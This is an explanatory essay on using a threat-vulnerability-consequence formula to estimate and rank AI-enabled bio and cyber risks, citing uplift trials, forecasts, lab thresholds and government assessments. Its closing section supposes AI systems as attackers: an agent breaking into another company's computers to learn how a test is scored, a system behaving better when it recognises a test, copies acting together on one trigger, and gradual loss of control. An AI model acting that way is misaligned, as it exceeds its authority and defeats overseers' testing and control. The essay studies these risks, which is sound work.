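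For the three core tasks together, the confidence interval also extends to a 2.6-fold increase, which would raise 6.6 percent to about 17 percent. The trial therefore doesn't quite rule out the rise of ten percentage points that Righetti modelled. However, his threshold is for a complete procedure, and the trial split the work into simplified tasks.

Hong and colleagues gave participants a working laboratory and its supplies, so their results don't reflect how hard it is to obtain either. They measured one part of V, for novices, with models that are now well over a year old. They caution against using the results as an estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier models.

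The evidence on C is mostly argument. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* describes an especially damaging scenario in which a sophisticated attacker uses AI tools to make an agent significantly more dangerous than those found in nature. Righetti's central estimate rises from 14,000 to 50,000 deaths a year if AI also helps people identify viruses that could cause epidemics. But part of that increase belongs in V, because he counts an attack as successful only if it starts an epidemic, and a virus that spreads more easily is more likely to start one.

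Some forecasters have estimated AI's combined effect on all three terms. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if language models reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. As Hong and colleagues note, leading models already outperform experts on tests of this kind, yet the novices in the trial gained little. The surveyed experts may have overestimated how readily high test scores translate into laboratory success.

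The institute asked 77 forecasters, again a mix of experts and generalists, to predict the trial's results. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster expected 27 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. For a hypothetical trial in which AI raised novices' success rate from 5 to 25 percent, they put the outbreak risk at 0.7 percent, compared with 0.3 percent without the uplift.

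A fivefold rise in novices' laboratory success only about doubled the forecast risk. That would make sense if novices accounted for about a third of the original risk and the rest came from skilled attackers and laboratory accidents, which help for novices would not affect.

### Why a threshold is not a risk estimate

Anthropic assesses its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It has CB-2 capabilities if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop novel ones. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In September Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty".

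Neither threshold specifies how many people would attempt an attack. Suppose a model that reaches CB-1 raises the novices' chance of success in the earlier example from 0.5 to 2 percent. With 0.08 novice attempts a year, this adds 0.0012 successful attacks a year, more than the skilled actors' total contribution. With 0.001 attempts a year, it adds 0.000015. The added risk differs by a factor of 80 even though the model and the threshold are the same.

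A model can also add risk without reaching the next threshold. Anthropic thought that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers even though it fell short of CB-2. If such help raised skilled actors' chance of success from 5 to 10 percent, it would double the number of their successful attacks.

V depends on what users can get a model to do, which may be less than the capabilities that thresholds describe. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work such as virology. This did not change the model's capabilities, and it changed V only if some of the newly permitted answers would help an attacker.

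Anthropic's February 2026 policy puts less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall risk assessments, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of one of the company's model reports. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique of the Mythos 5.1 judgement, encourages the company to develop new tests with third parties and to conduct independent risk assessments.

### Novices, trained scientists and the remaining barriers

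Researchers disagree about whose uplift matters most. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, considers lower barriers for inexperienced people the most immediate risk. The main argument for this view is that inexperienced people far outnumber experts. Righetti estimates that about 20 million people worldwide have a science or engineering degree and enough money for the equipment, compared with about 150,000 with doctorates in laboratory biology. In his AI scenario, the first group accounts for more than 60 percent of the risk.

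One reason to worry about people with some training is that they can make better use of AI's help. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, while trained users can do both. The scientists Anthropic blocked fit this concern if their aims were hostile. Trained people may also need only a small improvement at one difficult step.

The disagreement depends partly on assumptions about intent. In his baseline, Righetti assumes that someone with a biology PhD is ten times as likely to attempt an attack as someone with a bachelor's degree, and he rates the evidence on this factor as low. If the two groups were equally likely to try, the larger group, people with bachelor's degrees, would matter much more.

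Other researchers doubt that AI changes V much for anyone, because an attacker still needs materials, a working laboratory, practical skill and months without detection. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent roughly $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction, but failed several times to make biological weapons before turning to a chemical one. Attackers also have to persist, and Righetti estimates that of the people who put a month into such a project, only about a third would continue for three months and 8 percent for a year.

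Arithmetic supports this argument. If one step in a chain already succeeds with probability p, making it certain multiplies V by 1/p. Perfect help therefore raises V by a quarter for a step that people complete 80 percent of the time, but twentyfold for one they complete 5 percent of the time. Walsh judged that an unskilled attacker already had a high chance of completing the first step, forming a plan, and a low chance at the three that follow. If so, chatbots that only help with planning would add little to V.

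Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, disagree, using examples to argue that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. They consider what guidance a model can give, whereas Hong and colleagues tested what novices could do with it and found little benefit from mid-2025 models. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) described the studies available at the time as at an early stage and often speculative.

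The barriers argument is weakest if AI helps with several steps at once. Doubling the chance of success at each of three steps raises V eightfold, even if no single improvement looks alarming. The experts Righetti interviewed mostly saw no single barrier that stops every attempt, and compared the defences to layers of Swiss cheese, each with holes. People also rarely attempt these attacks partly because they are difficult. If AI made success visibly more likely, T could rise along with V, and a forecast based on the few past attempts would miss the increase.

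## Can the formula rank AI-enabled threats against one another?

To rank threats, an analyst needs the probability of each one and the amount of harm it would cause. When US agencies first assessed how AI might harm the country's infrastructure, almost none gave probabilities.

An October 2023 executive order gave nine agencies 90 days to assess AI risks in the sectors they oversee, such as water, power and finance. They submitted 17 assessments, covering 16 sectors and one subsector. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, checked whether each assessment covered six basic activities: documenting the method, identifying uses of AI, identifying the risks, evaluating the level of each risk, proposing countermeasures, and matching countermeasures to risks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that none of the 17 fully covered all six.

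All 17 assessments listed uses of AI, and 16 proposed countermeasures. Most described threats, vulnerabilities and possible impacts, but only one gave a likelihood. None measured the level of risk, which requires both the probability of an event and the magnitude of its harm. Partly for that reason, seven assessments matched countermeasures to risks only in part, and ten did not match them at all.

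The agencies blamed the short deadline, the pace of change in AI and a lack of data. DHS also had not asked for likelihoods in its template, and its August 2024 revision still did not fully cover them. Even a complete template might leave a gap, because GAO describes likelihood as the probability that a threat is capable of exploiting a vulnerability. That is closer to V than to T × V, and an agency could estimate it without considering whether anyone would try to exploit the vulnerability.

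DHS agreed to fix the guidance and expected to finish by March 2025. As of February 2026, GAO still listed its recommendation as open, because DHS had paused the work during a wider review of infrastructure policy. The new target was 31 March 2027.

DHS has also commissioned a broader comparison. A 2022 law requires it to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk with FEMA, and the two had RAND produce one. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) compares AI with asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. It reports that the largest volcanic eruptions occur about once in 15,000 years, and that estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war this century range from negligible to above 80 percent. It calls the likelihood of an AI-enabled catastrophe "deeply uncertain".

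Henry Willis had also led the 2005 RAND report that urged DHS to adopt expected annual consequences. In 2024 his team chose not to base the comparison on probabilities because it thought doing so "would submerge more information than it would reveal". There was too little evidence on new risks such as AI, and the team doubted that even a structured survey of experts would make up for that. Instead, it asked the same questions about each hazard, including how a catastrophe could unfold, what it would damage and how good the evidence was.

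AI is also hard to rank in such a list because one of its main dangers is making the other threats worse. A pandemic started with AI's help belongs under both "AI" and "pandemics", so an analyst who ranks the two against each other counts it twice. Ranking specific attacks avoids this, but the analyst still has to estimate the probability of each one.

### When a guess decides the order

In *Security ROI*, a 2008 essay on his blog, the security technologist Bruce Schneier argued that multiplying probability by cost fails for rare and expensive events. He was criticising annualised loss expectancy, a formula businesses use to set security budgets, which multiplies the cost of an incident by the chance that it happens in a given year. A shop with a 10 percent annual chance of a $10,000 robbery has an expected loss of $1,000 a year, and local crime records can be used to estimate both the chance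 and the cost.

No such records exist for a deadly explosion at a chlorine plant. Schneier suggested that someone might estimate the cost at $100 million to $10 billion, and the odds at one in 10 million to one in 100,000 a year. Multiplying these estimates gives a justifiable spending level of anywhere from $10 to $100,000 a year.

Schneier's formula has two factors, but the objection also applies to the three-factor formula. T × V is the yearly probability of a successful attack, so the three-factor formula splits Schneier's probability into two parts without making it any less uncertain. The split helps when there is evidence about one part. For example, laboratory trials with novices provide some evidence about V for biological attacks, but T remains a guess.

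Suppose an AI-enabled attack would kill 10 million people. If the probability of a successful attack is 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected loss is 1,000 deaths a year. If the probability is 1 in 1,000,000, the expected loss is 10 deaths a year. A more familiar threat that kills an average of 100 people a year would rank below the attack in the first case and above it in the second.

Fifty years without such an attack would hardly show which probability is right, since the chance of that is 99.5 percent at the higher probability and 99.995 percent at the lower. An analyst could average the two guesses, but the ranking would then depend on the weight given to each. The catastrophe would rank above the familiar threat only if the analyst gave the higher guess more than about a 9 percent chance of being right. The order is secure only when the gap between the threats is larger than the uncertainty.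 If the familiar threat killed 5,000 people a year, for example, it would rank first on either guess.

Ranking the threats also requires a common unit of harm. Willis and colleagues considered damage to ecosystems, social stability and human capabilities as well as deaths, because an event that kills relatively few people could still stop a society from functioning. For example, a cyber threat might have an expected annual loss of 2 deaths and $5 billion, and a biological threat 300 deaths and $500 million. If the analyst values a life at $10 million, the cyber threat ranks first, at about $5 billion against $3.5 billion. At $20 million a life, the biological threat ranks first. Either ranking is defensible, but anyone who publishes one should state the value they placed on a life.

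Schneier nonetheless wrote in *Does Risk Management Make Sense?*, another essay from 2008, that nobody can avoid risk management, and that the alternative to using data is reacting to emotions, hunches and anecdotes. An official who refuses to rank threats still has to divide a budget among them. He advised treating risk calculations as a general guide and mistrusting those from people with an agenda. He had security vendors in mind, but AI companies that estimate the risk of their own products also have an interest in the answer.

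### Why cyber risk needs separate terms

Cyber attacks are common, so analysts have far more data on them than on biological attacks, but it is hard to tell whether those data measure threat, vulnerability or consequence. Suppose AI tools help people find more software flaws, and the number recorded in a year doubles from 50,000 to 100,000 while the share that attackers exploit stays at 1.4 percent. The number of exploited flaws would double from 700 to 1,400, but analysts would still have to decide whether to count the increase as a rise in threat or in vulnerability.

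The number of exploited flaws then doubles too, from 700 to 1,400, but the risk doesn't necessarily double. Recording a flaw doesn't create it, and if the software's makers repair it before attackers notice, V falls even as the count rises. V goes up if attackers learn of the flaw from the public record and strike before the repair reaches users. The count is a poor measure of T, since attackers might use one flaw against a single company or thousands. It doesn't measure C at all, because C depends on whether the victim is a shop or a power station.

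T should be defined here as the number of attempts rather than the probability of an attempt. Someone will almost certainly attempt a cyber attack on any large company this year, so that probability is close to 1 for all of them and cannot help to rank them. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one success. An AI system that only made attempts cheaper could therefore raise the risk a great deal by increasing their number, even if no single attack became more likely to succeed.

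*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separates these effects. It uses a Bayesian network to model attack scenarios with and without AI. In this kind of diagram, the probability of each event depends on the events that influence it. The paper reports separate increases for attack efficacy, volume and targets. Efficacy corresponds roughly to V and volume to T.

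Estimates of V can also go out of date while the AI model stays the same. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested how much an attacker could improve an AI agent with a small computing budget, equivalent to running one high-end AI chip for eight hours. The agent's success rate on a set of hacking puzzles rose by more than 40 percent from its starting rate, with no outside help, so an agent that had solved half the puzzles would now solve more than 70 percent.

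The test used 36 puzzles from a competition for high-school students, so it does not measure V for any real target. The gains would probably be smaller against a live system that reacts to failed attempts. But a developer who tests a model once, at release, may be measuring the least that attackers will get out of it. Two models could also swap places in a ranking if one responds better to this kind of improvement.

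### Keeping the terms without the multiplication

Some researchers keep the formula's notation but don't use it for arithmetic. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) wrote Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability, but specified that "×" "merely indicates interaction". The equation can then serve as a checklist for reducing a risk, but it can't be used to determine whether a chemical plant is riskier than a dam. In the paper's example, a chemical plant can use less dangerous chemicals, move away from towns or give its workers protective clothing, and each measure reduces a different term.

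They also proposed dividing by the ability to cope with an accident. Nobody can recover from an existential risk, one that would permanently curtail humanity's potential, so they concluded that the risk is limitless. Every existential risk would then tie for first place, and a far-fetched one would outrank an ordinary pandemic that was almost certain to happen. Another of their measures, "nines of reliability", avoids this. A 99.99 percent chance of avoiding disaster scores four, and each further nine cuts the chance of disaster tenfold. This measure could rank existential threats by probability, but their probabilities are unknown.

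*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) diagrams the steps from a source of danger to the harm for each of six AI catastrophes. In the biological case, a developer releases a design tool, a malicious person uses it to help make a biological agent and releases the agent, and people die. The diagram also shows where someone could intervene, from limiting the tool to preparing hospitals. Chin assigns no probabilities or severities, so the diagrams do not rank the six catastrophes.

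In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that scenarios need estimates to help anyone weigh one risk against another, and that estimates made without scenarios tend to cover whatever is easiest to measure. In AI, that has mostly been model capabilities. Touzet and colleagues treat a capability score as one input to a risk model, because it leaves out how attackers behave and whom they target.

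They also criticise existing estimates for ignoring how the steps depend on one another. If an attack has two steps and each has a 10 percent chance of success, multiplying gives 1 percent. But if the same skill decides both, anyone who manages one will manage the other, and the true figure is 10 percent. The error can be much larger for longer chains, which matters when analysts compare a threat with many steps to one with few.

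Even a careful ranking leaves out threats nobody has thought of, which in effect gives them a T of zero. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, consider this the central weakness of AI risk analysis. They propose that one team write detailed stories of possible catastrophes while insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate how likely and how costly each would be. As a precedent they cite the US terrorism insurance programme, which has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. This is only a partial precedent, because the programme told insurers to assume the bomb had gone off, so they had to estimate C but not T.

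The newest of these proposals is designed to keep the estimates current by monitoring an AI system for as long as it is in use. In *CENTRY*, published in November, Banerjee and Raju (2026) define risk as expected loss and describe a model that predicts how the system will interact with its surroundings. The model treats any deviation from its predictions as evidence of a hidden problem in the system's training data, hardware or algorithms. It then revises its risk ratings and can restrict the suspected part.

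This would help with estimates that go out of date, such as the one-time capability score, but not with ranking a biological attack against a blackout, because CENTRY tracks one AI system and divides that system's risk among its components. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that they divide the risk this way for convenience and that the components may interact. The model also has no direct measurements of the probability or size of the harm. It infers its ratings from behaviour, which works best for problems that show up often, and a catastrophe that has never happened provides little data.

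### When the AI system is the attacker

In all the cases so far, a person attacks with AI's help. T can also describe an AI system that acts against its operators, if T means the probability that the system takes a particular harmful action in a given period. But T is usually judged by intent and capability, which is a problem here. Hendrycks and Mazeika likewise define a threat as a hazard with intent to exploit a vulnerability. Chin points out that a sudden loss of control over an AI system does not require the system to intend harm, only to be competent enough to carry out plans that end in catastrophe.

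An AI agent might break into another company's computers during a test solely to find out how the test is scored. An analyst who looked only for hostile intent would set the threat term, T, too low.

In one respect T is easier to estimate for an AI system than for a terrorist, because testers can run the same system thousands of times. If it takes no harmful action in 3,000 independent trials, they can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about one in 1,000. But a rate just under that would mean almost 1,000 harmful actions in a million uses. The estimate assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the system does not behave better when it recognises a test. A system that behaves better when it recognises a test is an adaptive adversary, like the attacker who reads the defender's ranking.

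Operators can also lower T directly by retraining the system, an option DHS does not have with terrorists. But the same test results may lead them to trust it with more, which raises C.

A further problem is that copies of a model may act together. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of acting against the company this year. If the copies behave independently, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one does so, and probably only one or two will. If they all respond to the same trigger, there is a 0.1 percent chance that all 1,000 act at once. The expected number of rogue copies is one in both cases, so multiplying it by the damage from a single copy gives both the same risk, even though 1,000 copies working together might do far more than 1,000 times the damage of one.

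The formula fits worst when nobody attacks. In Chin's model of gradual loss of control, many AI systems slowly take over work and decisions until people can no longer manage without them, with no attacker and no moment of attack. As a precedent, he cites the "flash crash" of May 2010, when one large sell order set off a chain of automated trading that briefly wiped almost $1 trillion off US share prices. The crash didn't require an attempted attack, so T would have been zero, and the product formula would have put the risk at zero too.
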